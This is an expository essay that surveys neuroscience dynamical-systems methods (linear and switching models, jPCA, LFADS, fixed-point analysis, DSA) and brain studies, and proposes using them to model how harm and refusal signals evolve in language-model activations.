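In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a separate harm direction at every layer and followed the last token's projection through the network. The projection rose steadily with depth for harmful prompts but stayed flat or wavered for harmless ones. They reduced each curve to seven numbers, including its total rise, its curvature and the layer where it first became high, and trained a small classifier on them. On OLMo2-7B, the classifier reached an average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, of 89.3, against 85.0 for the better of two simpler activation-based methods. Unlike the single-point version of SALO, this classifier depends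 on the order of the values. But it only labels a finished curve, and doesn't supply a rule for predicting the second half from the first.

To help explain the late drop in refusal score, a dynamical model would have to do better than a lookup table with one average score for harmful requests during the reasoning and another at the closing tokens. Every trace ends its reasoning with the same closing template, so this table would reproduce both the plateau and the drop without any memory of earlier states. A fitted dynamical model would add something if it could use activations from the middle of the reasoning to predict which prompts will show the largest drop, or how much smaller the drop will be when the reasoning stops halfway.

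## Choosing a dynamical model from neuroscience

A lookup table of average values gives the same forecast for every prompt of the same kind. To forecast individual cases, a researcher needs a rule that computes the next state from the current one. Neuroscientists have developed several kinds of rule, which differ in how they allow the state to change and in how much the researcher has to infer from incomplete recordings. A restrictive rule is easy to interpret but may be unable to produce the behaviour in question, while a flexible one can be wrong even if it fits the recordings closely.

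### A linear rule

The usual starting point is the linear dynamical system, which is the linear rule and readout from the first section with noise added:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise,

y(t) = Cx(t) + noise,

The matrix A determines how the state x changes by itself, B how the input u changes it, and C how the state appears in the recording y.

The eigenvalues of A describe what the state does without input. An eigenvector is a direction that A only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. After t steps, the state's component along that direction is λ^t times its starting value. With λ = 0.9, about half remains after seven steps. With λ = 1.1, the component doubles in about seven steps, and with λ = 1 it never changes. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, r(cos θ ± i sin θ). In suitable coordinates, the state then rotates by θ at each step while its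 length changes by the factor r. If θ is 30 degrees and r is 0.95, the state completes a turn every 12 steps and shrinks to 54 per cent of its original length over the first turn.

If a researcher has recorded x and u at every step, ordinary regression gives A and B. Neuroscientists usually have only y, so they must estimate the states as well, and the answer is not unique. For any invertible matrix T, replacing x by Tx, A by TAT⁻¹, B by TB and C by CT⁻¹ changes no prediction. The individual entries of A therefore mean little, because they depend on the choice of T, but its eigenvalues are the same for every T.

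A linear rule cannot have two separate attractors, and it makes the effect of a push proportional to the push's size, wherever the state is. In the one-number switch from the first section, a single push fades but two in a row have a lasting effect. In a linear model, one push and two pushes would either both fade or both leave a permanent trace. Sudden changes in behaviour do not rule out a linear model, though, because steadily accumulating examples of a persona can also produce them. *Building population models for large-scale neural recordings* (Hurwitz, Kudryashova and colleagues, 2021) describes linear models as efficient but unable to capture the non-linear dynamics that researchers think underlie decision-making. Linear models are still the right baseline, because a more complicated model is an improvement only if it forecasts better.

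### A rule that only rotates

jPCA is a method for finding rotations. It fits a linear rule in continuous time, dx/dt = Mx, and requires M to be skew-symmetric, so that swapping its rows and columns changes the sign of every entry. With two dimensions, this leaves only

dx_1/dt = −ωx_2 and dx_2/dt = ωx_1.

The velocity is always at right angles to the state, because x_1(−ωx_2) + x_2(ωx_1) = 0. The state therefore circles the origin at a constant distance. The eigenvalues of M are ±iω, so a full turn takes 2π/ω time units, or about 63 when ω = 0.1.

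Recordings come in discrete steps, for which *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* gives the approximation x(t+1) = (I + M)x(t), where I is the identity matrix. With ω = 0.1, this approximation lengthens the state by about half a per cent at each step and by 37 per cent over a full turn. The exact rule, x(t+1) = e^M x(t), keeps the length constant.

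*Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, which credits jPCA to Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, describes the usual steps before the fit. The researcher averages the trials for each condition, rescales and smooths the firing rates, and subtracts the mean across conditions at each moment. Principal component analysis then reduces the data to the six dimensions with the most variance. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* reports that keeping only six helps to avoid spurious rotations. Subtracting the mean across conditions would also be useful for language models. In the reasoning traces of the previous section, it would remove the part of the late drop that all harmful requests share, leaving only the differences between them.

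jPCA returns three planes and a speed of rotation for each. To judge the fit, *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* divides the variance explained by the best skew-symmetric matrix by the variance explained by the best unrestricted one. A ratio near 1 means that a pure rotation does almost as well as any linear rule, but both may do badly. If they explain 10 and 11 per cent of the variance, the ratio is still 0.91.

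The method does not always find rotation. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, found no rotational dynamics during grasping. But the method suits only a researcher who already has a reason to expect rotation, and a refusal that settles and then persists is not a rotation. A loop in the data is also weak evidence of rotational dynamics, because any two signals that rise and fall one after the other trace a loop when plotted against each other. A harm readout that peaked shortly before a refusal readout would trace a loop with it even if neither affected the other.

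### Rules that change between regimes

A switching linear system has several linear rules and a discrete variable z that selects one at each step:

x(t+1) = A_z x(t) + b_z + Bu(t) + noise.

Each regime has its own matrix A_z and constant b_z. In the basic version, z changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current regime. In the recurrent version, those probabilities also depend on the state x, so a change in x can cause a switch.

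This difference matters for explaining refusal. Take two regimes with the rules

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.5 + u(t) when x is negative,

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5 + u(t) otherwise.

The attractors are again −1 and 1. From rest at −1, one push of 0.8 takes the state to −0.2, and it then returns through −0.6 and −0.8. If a second push of 0.8 comes on the next step, the state reaches 0.2 instead of −0.6, and the other rule then takes it to 1. Two straight lines therefore reproduce the main behaviour of the cubic rule in the first section. If z changed only at random, the model could describe a conversation's move from a complying regime to a refusing one, but it could not explain why a particular message caused that move.

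The researcher has to choose the number of regimes in a switching model, and the model will divide a smoothly curved rule into pieces as readily as it finds real modes. Some regimes in a language model don't have to be inferred, because the researcher already knows which tokens belong to the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and can fit a separate rule to each. Inferred regimes are worth adding if they make forecasts more accurate than the known regimes do.

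### Inferring a trajectory from a single noisy trial

Averaging trials hides whatever differs between them, such as the moment at which an animal makes up its mind. Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, designed their method to recover the trajectory of each trial separately. The name stands for latent factor analysis via dynamical systems. The method treats recorded spikes as the noisy output of a recurrent neural network, the generator:

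g(t) = RNN(g(t−1), u(t)),

f(t) = W_f g(t),

r(t) = exp(W_r f(t)).

Here g is the generator's state, f is a short list of smooth factors, and r is the list of firing rates. The two linear maps also include constants. Each neuron's spike count is then drawn from a Poisson distribution whose mean is that neuron's rate in r.

To reproduce a trial, the generator needs a starting state g(0) and possibly some inputs. A second network reads the whole trial forwards and backwards and estimates g(0). A third, the controller, estimates an input u(t) at every step. Training maximises

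log-likelihood of the spikes − penalty on g(0) and u,

where the penalty grows as the estimates move away from a prior distribution centred on zero. Sussillo and colleagues explain the inferred inputs in terms of surprise. If a powerful generator can't produce the data by itself, then something outside the recorded population must have disturbed it.

LFADS returns a starting state, a set of inputs and a smooth trajectory for each trial, as well as a trained network that the researcher can study. It suits large collections of short, noisy trials. However, the inputs depend partly on the prior, so *lfads-torch* (Sedler and Pandarinath, 2023) lets users replace the prior, for example with one that permits occasional large inputs. It also includes a training method that stops the network from simply copying its data.

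The LFADS encoder reads the whole trial before estimating the starting state, so a smooth trajectory is not a forecast. If a researcher applied LFADS to complete conversations, the estimated starting state could contain information about a refusal ten turns later. Only prediction beyond the observed period is relevant to a claim that the model has learned a rule, and Sedler and Pandarinath score it separately. On recordings from a monkey reaching through a maze, LFADS scored 0.35 bits per spike for neurons withheld from the input but 0.24 for future activity.

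### A good fit with the wrong rule

A flexible generator can reproduce activity using movements that the real system never makes. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, measured this with simulated neurons driven by a known three-dimensional system. They compared recurrent networks with neural ordinary differential equations. In a recurrent network, a more complicated rule for changing the state needs more units and therefore a larger state. A neural ordinary differential equation uses a separate network to calculate how fast the state changes, so its rule can be complicated while its state stays small.

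The recurrent network needed ten dimensions to reconstruct the activity as well as the differential equation did with three. The true states explained 94 per cent of the variance in the states inferred by the three-dimensional differential equation, but only 69 per cent for the best recurrent network, which had 50 dimensions. Most of the remaining variance in that network's states had no counterpart in the true system. Reconstruction alone would not always have identified the right model. For another simulated system, differential equations with five and ten dimensions fitted better than one with the correct three.

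One cause is a readout that ignores part of the state. If y depends only on x_1, x_2 can move in any way that helps the model predict x_1, and the data do not otherwise constrain it. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces ODIN, a model whose readout is approximately injective, meaning that different states produce different activity. ODIN recovered simulated systems more accurately and needed far fewer dimensions to match the best existing models on neural recordings from monkeys.

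The restriction assumes that the activity at one moment contains the whole state. The last token's activation in a language model may not, just as a photograph of a pendulum shows its position but not its velocity. So a researcher who wants a simple model must first check that it doesn't leave out part of the state. The best available way to check whether the method recovers the rule, and not only the activity, is to test it on simulated data with a known rule, processed in the same way as the real data.

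### Finding where a rule comes to rest

Once researchers have a non-linear rule, whether fitted or built into an artificial network, they still need to understand it. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for states that barely move. For a rule in discrete steps, this means minimising

q(x) = ½|F(x) − x|²

with the input held constant. (They used continuous time, where the speed is |F(x)| itself.) At a fixed point, q is zero. Simply running the system would find attractors, but not saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Minimising q finds both. The search can end in different places, so Sussillo and Barak started it from many states that the network had visited during its task.

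We then approximate the rule near each point by a linear one. In the cubic example, the slope of the rule is 1.5 − 1.5x². The slope is 1.5 at the fixed point 0, so a small displacement grows by half at every step. The slope is zero at −1 and 1, so a small displacement almost disappears in one step. With many dimensions, the slope becomes the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, and its eigenvalues have the same meaning as those of A.

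Sussillo and Barak applied this to a network of 1,000 units that they had trained to remember three bits, each set by the sign of the latest pulse on its own channel. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network used these saddles to change its memory, they gradually increased the size of one input pulse. The trajectory passed closer to a saddle each time and eventually crossed to the other attractor. This test connects a saddle found by the search to the effect of changing an input, which inspecting the geometry alone would not do.

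A region where the state moves slowly can also matter, even if the state never settles there. In the cubic rule, a steady input above about 0.19 removes the attractor near −1. With an input of 0.3, the state still slows to 0.11 per step as it passes −0.58, then speeds up towards the other side. Sussillo and Barak call such a slow region a ghost. In another of their networks, which had to average the last two pulses, a sheet of slow points stored the two values. An observer of a conversation could easily mistake a ghost for a stable position, because both look like a plateau over a few turns.

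The method requires a rule that a researcher can evaluate at any state, and each result holds only for the input used in the search. Sussillo and Barak deliberately used simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

### Comparing rules instead of shapes

Two networks can follow the same rule along paths that look different. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) to compare the rules. The method first joins each observation to several earlier ones:

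h(t) = (x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−p)).

Earlier observations can supply missing parts of the state, as two successive photographs of a pendulum show its velocity. They also make it easier to approximate a non-linear rule with a linear one. After compressing h, the method fits h(t+1) ≈ Ah(t) for each system and calculates

d(A_1, A_2) = min over C of ‖A_1 − CA_2Cᵀ‖,

where C can be any rotation or reflection. The distance is zero if one matrix becomes the other when the researcher turns the axes.

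Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks of four designs on the three-bit memory task. All the networks solved it with the same arrangement of attractors, but a comparison of shapes grouped them by design. DSA put them all close together. They also tested the opposite case, using three kinds of system, which had either two attractors, a line of resting states, or a single attractor. They tuned the inputs until the average trajectories looked the same. A comparison of shapes could not reliably separate the three kinds, but DSA separated them almost perfectly by using the random variation between trials.

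DSA can still give a large distance between systems that share a rule, or a small one between systems that do not. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) point out in *Beyond DSA* that the correct translation between two systems need not be a rotation or reflection. Consider two linear systems, one whose matrix has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5), and another whose matrix has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5). Changing to axes that are not perpendicular turns one exactly into the other, but their DSA distance is 0.85, which is large for matrices of this size. Ostrow and colleagues had noted that C could range over all invertible matrices if the only aim was to detect equivalent systems. That would fix this example, but systems with different rules could still have a small distance, because some systems with matching linear descriptions are not equivalent.

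Godara and colleagues instead allow only translations that correspond to a relabelling of the original states. Their method identified equivalent systems that DSA missed, but they had given their method a family of relabellings that included the right one. Choosing that family would be a large part of the problem with real data.

The size of a DSA distance is also hard to interpret on its own. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) provides a scale by shuffling the time steps of one system ten times and measuring the distance again. The shuffled system serves as a null model because it has the same activations but no consistent rule. If the rules are already available as equations, the method in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) can compare them without simulating trajectories.

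### Separating internal dynamics from input

All of these methods face the same difficulty if part of the input is missing. Suppose a readout takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The system may have received one pulse and be losing a tenth of its state at every step:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t).

Or it may have no memory and simply be copying an input that fades at that rate:

x(t+1) = u(t), with u(t) = 0.9x(t).

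The two explanations predict identical data, so a better method of fitting the data cannot distinguish them. LFADS would tend to return the first because it penalises inferred input, but the researcher chose that penalty. jPCA has no input term, although *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* raises the possibility that the rotations partly reflect feedback from the limb. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) notes that for any recurrent network there is a feedforward one that behaves the same way, so behaviour cannot distinguish the two explanations either.

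*Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior* (2024) recommends including measured inputs in the model so that their structure is not mistaken for internal dynamics. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) extended DSA by estimating A and B together and comparing each between systems. Even with known inputs, a standard regression can get B wrong if part of the state is unrecorded. Input also enters the unrecorded part and reaches the recorded part later, so the estimate of B includes some of the internal dynamics.

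They tested this on simulated systems with 20 dimensions, two of which the method could observe. The table shows how cleanly each method grouped systems that shared an internal rule or a response to input. The best possible score is 1.

| Method | Grouping by internal rule | Grouping by response to input |
|---|---|---|
| DSA without inputs | 0.60 | not available |
| Regression with inputs | 0.68 | 0.19 |
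| InputDSA, allowing for unrecorded state | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Huang and colleagues also tested the method on trained recurrent networks. When they replaced the true inputs with random numbers, comparisons of the internal rule remained close to the correct ones. They present this as robustness, but it also means that the comparisons in this test hardly depended on the inputs. The test is therefore weaker evidence than the simulation that the method can separate the influence of the internal rule from that of the inputs.

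Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation can fail when the input is itself a linear function of the state. If u(t) = kx(t), then

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) = (a + bk)x(t),

and the data determine only the sum a + bk. A language model comes close to this situation whenever it writes, because each token it produces becomes its next input. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) faces a similar loop in networks that act in an environment, and includes the network's previous action among the inputs. This records the loop but does not break it. Random sampling of tokens helps, since the random part of each choice doesn't depend on the state. In a conversation, the researcher can go further and assign the user's messages at random, whatever the model has just replied.

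### What changes when everything is visible

Much of this machinery compensates for the limits of brain recordings. In a language model with open weights, a researcher can record every activation without noise, knows every input token, and can repeat a run exactly with the same software and random seed. The researcher therefore doesn't need a Poisson model of spikes or an encoder that estimates the starting state. Versteeg and colleagues note in the ODIN paper that the dynamics of a biological circuit have to be estimated from activity, whereas researchers can examine those of an artificial network directly.

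Researchers also have the exact rule, which is the network itself, so a fitted dynamical model is a proposed simplification, to be judged by how much accuracy it loses. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, even a linear rule has 16.8 million entries in its matrix A, and regression cannot determine them uniquely from fewer than 4,096 transitions. A ten-turn conversation provides nine transitions, so regression would need more than 450 conversations at minimum, and many more for a reliable fit. In practice, a researcher will first reduce the activations to a few dimensions.

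Even with full access, that reduction brings back the problem of unrecorded neurons. The discarded dimensions still receive input and can affect the ones that remain, so the estimate of B can again absorb their influence. But here the researcher can restore the discarded dimensions and see whether the forecasts improve.

The absence of noise is also a drawback, because DSA used the small random disturbances in each trial to separate systems with identical average trajectories. A language model's activations have no such disturbances once the text is fixed, so the researcher has to supply them, either by sampling different tokens or by adding small vectors to the activations. Because runs repeat exactly, the researcher can easily measure a disturbance's effect by running the same conversation with and without it and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Under a linear rule, doubling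 the disturbance should double this difference at every later step. If it does, there is no reason yet to fit a switching model or a recurrent network.

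## What dynamical models established about brains, and how they misled

Neuroscientists can't run the same brain twice, with and without a disturbance, and subtract one recording from the other. They have mostly judged dynamical models by their fit to recordings. Among those that fit well, some led to predictions that nobody would have made from single neurons, while others described structure that much simpler features of the data could have produced.

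### Rotations during reaching

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys as they reached for targets on a screen. Two monkeys made only straight reaches, and the other two also made curved reaches around barriers. A delay before the signal to move gave the monkeys time to prepare. Each of the nine data sets covered 27 to 108 types of reach. Together, they contained 469 neurons recorded with single electrodes and 364 recordings from implanted arrays.

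If motor cortex represents features of the movement, its activity should differ between movements. If its activity instead follows a rule, preparation only has to set the starting state, and the rule then moves the state in the same way for every reach. Churchland and colleagues applied jPCA to the first 200 milliseconds of movement activity and found that the state rotated in the same direction for every type of reach, including those that curved in opposite directions. The clearest plane of rotation captured 28 per cent of the variance on average, and the best two or three planes together captured 50 to 70 per cent.

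They found no consistent rotations when they ran the same analysis on simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, simulated neurons tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, or recordings from the monkeys' muscles.

A further test gives better evidence than the rotations themselves. Churchland and colleagues showed that adding two rotations of fixed frequency could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. In this model, the starting state sets the size and phase of each rotation but not its speed, so a faster reach should involve a larger rotation, although most people would expect a faster one. Two monkeys had learned to reach quickly or slowly depending on the target's colour. The state rotated at 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones in one monkey, and at 12.2 and 13.5 in the other. The rotations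 were larger for fast reaches, as the model predicts.

The word "rotation" overstates some of this movement. Even the fastest rotations, at about 2.5 cycles per second, completed only half a turn in the 200 milliseconds analysed.

Later studies found similar patterns in humans and in other brain areas. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* reports them in two people with ALS who moved a cursor with a finger. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* lists applications of jPCA to visual, auditory, prefrontal and parietal cortex, among other areas. This range weakens the original interpretation, because few of these areas generate movements. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found rotations in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the limb, when an outside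 force pushed a monkey's arm. Suresh and colleagues found no rotations during grasping, which shows that they are not a general property of motor cortex.

### Rotations from neurons that respond in order

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, looked for a simpler cause in the original data. They sorted 218 neurons from one of the monkeys by the time of their peak activity. The neurons became active one after another, in roughly the same order for all 108 types of reach.

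Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 neurons that resembled motor cortex only in that they responded in sequence. In each condition, each neuron produced one bell-shaped response of random height, slightly later than the neuron before it. jPCA found rotations when the whole sequence started 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions, but none when all the neurons responded at the same time. They add that jPCA would find rotations even if the neurons came from different monkeys and so didn't form a circuit.

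The shift in starting time matters because jPCA normally subtracts the mean across conditions, which removes any sequence that is the same in all of them. Without the shift, the method returned only noise. Lebedev and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the method, but I think the subtraction worked as intended. Churchland and colleagues aligned their data to the start of each movement and found rotations without adding a shift, so a sequence shared by all reaches can't fully explain their result. It could still be part of the explanation if neural activity begins at different times relative to the movement for different reaches.

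Lebedev and colleagues also used regression to turn the same recordings into a figure of eight, and the result held up on reaches left out of the fit. The shape of a trajectory therefore proves little. A figure of eight would at least fail the test for a complete state because, unlike a circle, it crosses itself, and the state moves in a different direction each time it reaches the crossing. No rule that depends only on those two coordinates could produce this unless an input differed between the two visits.

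### A null model that keeps the simpler structure

The usual control for a population result is to shuffle the data and repeat the analysis, but the choice of shuffle matters. Shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron preserves that neuron's responses but destroys the correlations between neurons. If the real data look more dynamical than the shuffled data, those correlations might be the only reason.

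*Structure in neural population recordings* (Elsayed and Cunningham, 2017) introduced a stricter control, designed to preserve three features that neuroscientists already know about: the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time, and the correlation of signals across neurons (Li, 2018, *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*). A recording is a block of numbers arranged by time, neuron and condition, and each feature corresponds to the correlations along one side.

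The researcher generates many random blocks that match the real one in these respects and runs the full analysis on each, for example measuring how well a rotation explains the activity. If only 3 of 1,000 random blocks score as high as the real recording, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.004. If 300 do, the rotation is an expected by-product of simpler features. The motor cortex recordings passed this test, because their dynamical structure was stronger than expected from the three features.

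Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure*, reached a similar conclusion without looking for rotations. If activity follows a linear rule from a starting state of six numbers, the response in any condition is a weighted sum of six basic patterns, one for each number, whether there are 27 conditions or 108. If neurons instead reflect a few external variables, a few basic patterns can describe all the neurons, but each condition can be different. The data should therefore look simplest across conditions under a dynamical account and simplest across neurons under the alternative. Of the existing motor cortex models they examined, only the dynamical ones matched the recordings.

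Neither result shows where the dynamics come from. A null model can rule out smoothness and correlation as explanations, but an input from another brain area could have rich structure of its own. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, address this by studying how single trials differ from their average. Suppose that

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t) + noise,

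where the input u(t) is the same on every trial of a given condition. The average over trials, m(t), then follows

m(t+1) = Am(t) + u(t).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the input. If r(t) = x(t) − m(t), then

r(t+1) = Ar(t) + noise.

So researchers can infer the internal rule from the small deviations without measuring the input, as long as the input is the same on every trial. In macaque prefrontal cortex, Galgali and colleagues found that the deviations died away, and concluded that inputs from other areas probably drove the pronounced rotations during eye movements. A real rotation that passes a null test can therefore originate outside the area where it appears.

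### How context selects an input

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, gave two monkeys a task that a fixed readout can't solve. The monkeys saw a cloud of coloured, moving dots, and a cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. They answered by looking at one of two targets, and they largely ignored the irrelevant feature.

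The analysis combined 388 single neurons with 1,014 multi-unit recordings, each of which mixes several nearby neurons. Most were recorded in separate sessions. Mante and colleagues reduced the activity to 12 principal components and used regression to find four axes within them, for choice, motion, colour and context.

The results from monkey A contradicted three obvious explanations for how the brain ignores the irrelevant feature: that it filters the feature out before it reaches prefrontal cortex, that the feature arrives along a different axis when it is irrelevant, and that the choice axis turns. The axes pointed in almost the same directions in both contexts, which counts against the last two explanations. Filtering failed because strong motion moved the activity further along the motion axis when it was irrelevant than moderate motion did when it was relevant, although only the moderate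 motion had much effect on the choice. Monkey F gave the same result for motion, but its colour signal was ambiguous and could have fitted the filtering explanation.

To find another mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task and examined its fixed points. In each context, the fixed points formed a line attractor, a row of resting states along which the network accumulated evidence. An input pushed the state off the line, and the state then relaxed back, but not always to where it had started.

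A rule with two numbers shows how this works. Let x_1 be the position along the choice axis and x_2 the distance from it. In the motion context, the rule is

x_1(t+1) = x_1(t) + 0.5x_2(t) and x_2(t+1) = 0.5x_2(t).

In the colour context, the plus sign becomes a minus:

x_1(t+1) = x_1(t) − 0.5x_2(t) and x_2(t+1) = 0.5x_2(t).

When x_2 is zero, the state doesn't change, so every point on the choice axis is a resting state. If a pulse of motion adds (1, 1) to a state at the origin, x_1 immediately becomes 1 in both contexts. In the motion context, it then continues through 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2. In the colour context, it falls through 0.5 and 0.25 towards 0, so the pulse has no lasting effect. After a pulse of colour, (1, −1), x_1 instead approaches 0 in the motion context and 2 in the colour context.

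The final position is the dot product of the pulse with what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. The selection vector is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. Only the rule changes between contexts, while the input and the choice axis stay the same. A readout of choice taken just after the pulse would be the same in both contexts, so it couldn't predict the outcome.

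The mechanism comes from the artificial network, and the monkeys' activity matches it only in part. In the network, the motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input, but in the monkeys they faded before the dots disappeared. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani later fitted linear models directly to monkey recordings (*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, 2024) and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. Context changed the internal rule in one and slightly changed the inputs in the other. The original study reported a small reduction in irrelevant inputs and concluded that it was too weak to explain the behaviour, but the newer models show that a subtle change may be enough.

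The computation may also differ between animals. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* applied the same population analysis to 3,495 neurons from seven rats performing a similar task. The rats' population activity closely resembled the monkeys', but the study found that individual rats used different computations, so similar trajectories are weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

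### The moment a rat makes up its mind

In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated the rule from the recordings instead of taking one from an artificial network. Twelve rats listened to randomly timed clicks from the left and right, and earned water by turning towards the side with more clicks. Probes in six frontal and striatal regions each recorded an average of 318 neurons per session.

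The random timing made it possible to separate input from internal dynamics. Their method, FINDR, fits a rule of the form

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise,

where z is a state of a few dimensions and u the clicks. Between clicks, the state moves according to F(z, 0), the internal dynamics. The effect of a click is F(z, u) − F(z, 0).

Two dimensions were enough to describe the activity. At first the clicks drove most of the state's movement, and the internal dynamics were slow. Later the internal dynamics became dominant, and the state turned sharply. Existing theories place the evidence on or near a line attractor that remains important throughout the decision. A version of FINDR restricted to these theories fitted the data less well across 27 sessions.

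Luo and colleagues suspected that the turn marked the moment of commitment. To estimate that moment on each trial, they built a simpler model in which one number, z, accumulates clicks until it reaches a bound at +B or −B. Each neuron has one weight for z before z reaches the bound and another afterward, so the whole population changes its response at the same moment.

This led to the prediction that clicks would have no influence on the rat's choice once it had made up its mind. Luo and colleagues lined up the trials by their estimated commitment times and measured how strongly clicks at each moment affected the choice. The influence dropped abruptly to zero after commitment. When they lined up the same kind of data by the start of the sound, they saw only a smooth curve, because commitment times varied widely between trials.

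The test used only 9,397 of 55,057 trials, because the model detected a commitment time in about a third of them and some of those times were too close to the start or end of the sound. If the model had simply picked moments when the evidence was already lopsided, later clicks would have mattered less but should still have had some effect. Rats were also less accurate on trials without a detected commitment, as the model predicts. I find this the most convincing use of a fitted dynamical model among these studies, because it identified an event that neither the sound nor the movement reveals.

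Averaging over trials can also make an abrupt turn look gradual. Suppose that on every trial the state moves right by one unit per step and then turns sharply upwards. If it turns after two steps on half of the trials and after four on the rest, the average moves right, then diagonally, then up. With many different turning times, the average becomes a smooth curve, even though every trial turned sharply. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found an early phase of straight accumulation followed by a rotation. Telling whether such a bend is gradual or abrupt requires single-trial data.

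### When a simpler description is enough

Population activity can follow a curve even when the underlying state has only one dimension. If one neuron fires at a rate x and another at x², their joint activity traces a parabola as x increases. Principal component analysis finds two dimensions, although x alone determines both rates.

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, allowed for this by jointly estimating the rule for a one-dimensional decision variable and a separate curve for each neuron that relates its firing rate to that variable. The neurons' responses varied widely, but the same variable could account for them, and their differences came from the shapes of their curves. This is still a dynamical model, with noise and attractors, but it doesn't need a complicated trajectory. It shows that a researcher can mistake a curved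 readout for a complicated rule.

The findings of Genkin and colleagues and Luo and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. The two-dimensional version of FINDR beat the one-dimensional version in 21 of 27 sessions, but the one-dimensional version only allowed each neuron's rate to rise or to fall with the latent variable z, not both. The simpler model of commitment has one decision variable, and a flexible tuning curve that changed suddenly near the bound could reproduce much of its switch in weights. Because the two studies used different species and tasks, both explanations would have to be compared on the same recordings to determine whether the state turns or the tuning curves bend.

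Working memory is a second case, in which a fixed direction persists while activity changes. Neurons in prefrontal cortex often change their firing while an animal holds something in mind, which can make a cross-temporal test fail. But in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, Murray and colleagues (2017) found a population-level representation of the remembered item that stayed stable throughout the delay.

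Both findings can hold at once. Suppose that the activity for one remembered item is

(1, cos θ, sin θ),

that the activity for another item is the negative of this, and that θ increases with time. A difference in means at θ = 0 points along (1, 1, 0). Half a turn later, the two activities are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and their dot products with that direction are both zero. The test has fallen to chance, yet the direction (1, 0, 0) separates the items perfectly at every moment. It uses only half of the squared signal, which is why a probe trained at one time doesn't choose it. Training one probe on all the times together would find it.

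A stable direction is useful to the rest of the brain because, as *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* points out, a downstream area would otherwise have to track how each neuron's coding changes during the delay. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) found a weaker kind of stability in four monkeys. The activity patterns changed, but their arrangement relative to one another stayed the same. That alone doesn't guarantee that a fixed readout will work, since a circle of patterns can keep its shape while it rotates.

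### Asking a monkey to break the rule

All the evidence so far comes from activity that the animals produced naturally. A monkey's motor cortex might follow the same path every time because its circuits allow no other, or because the task never required another. The recordings would be identical in either case, and any model would fit them equally well. Researchers had long suspected that the circuits constrain the path, but found this hard to test because they would have to perturb neural activity finely and in many ways, according to the Grantome description of a grant for such experiments.

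A brain-computer interface translates recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor, so the experimenter can decide which patterns of activity earn a reward. Emily Oby, Aaron Batista, Byron Yu and colleagues used one in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). They first observed the natural paths of activity in motor cortex, then challenged monkeys to produce different ones, including the same path in reverse. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the monkeys couldn't do this, even though they could see the effects of their neural activity and received rewards for success. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural population activity is a one way highway* describes the result as evidence that the activity has to follow specific sequences.

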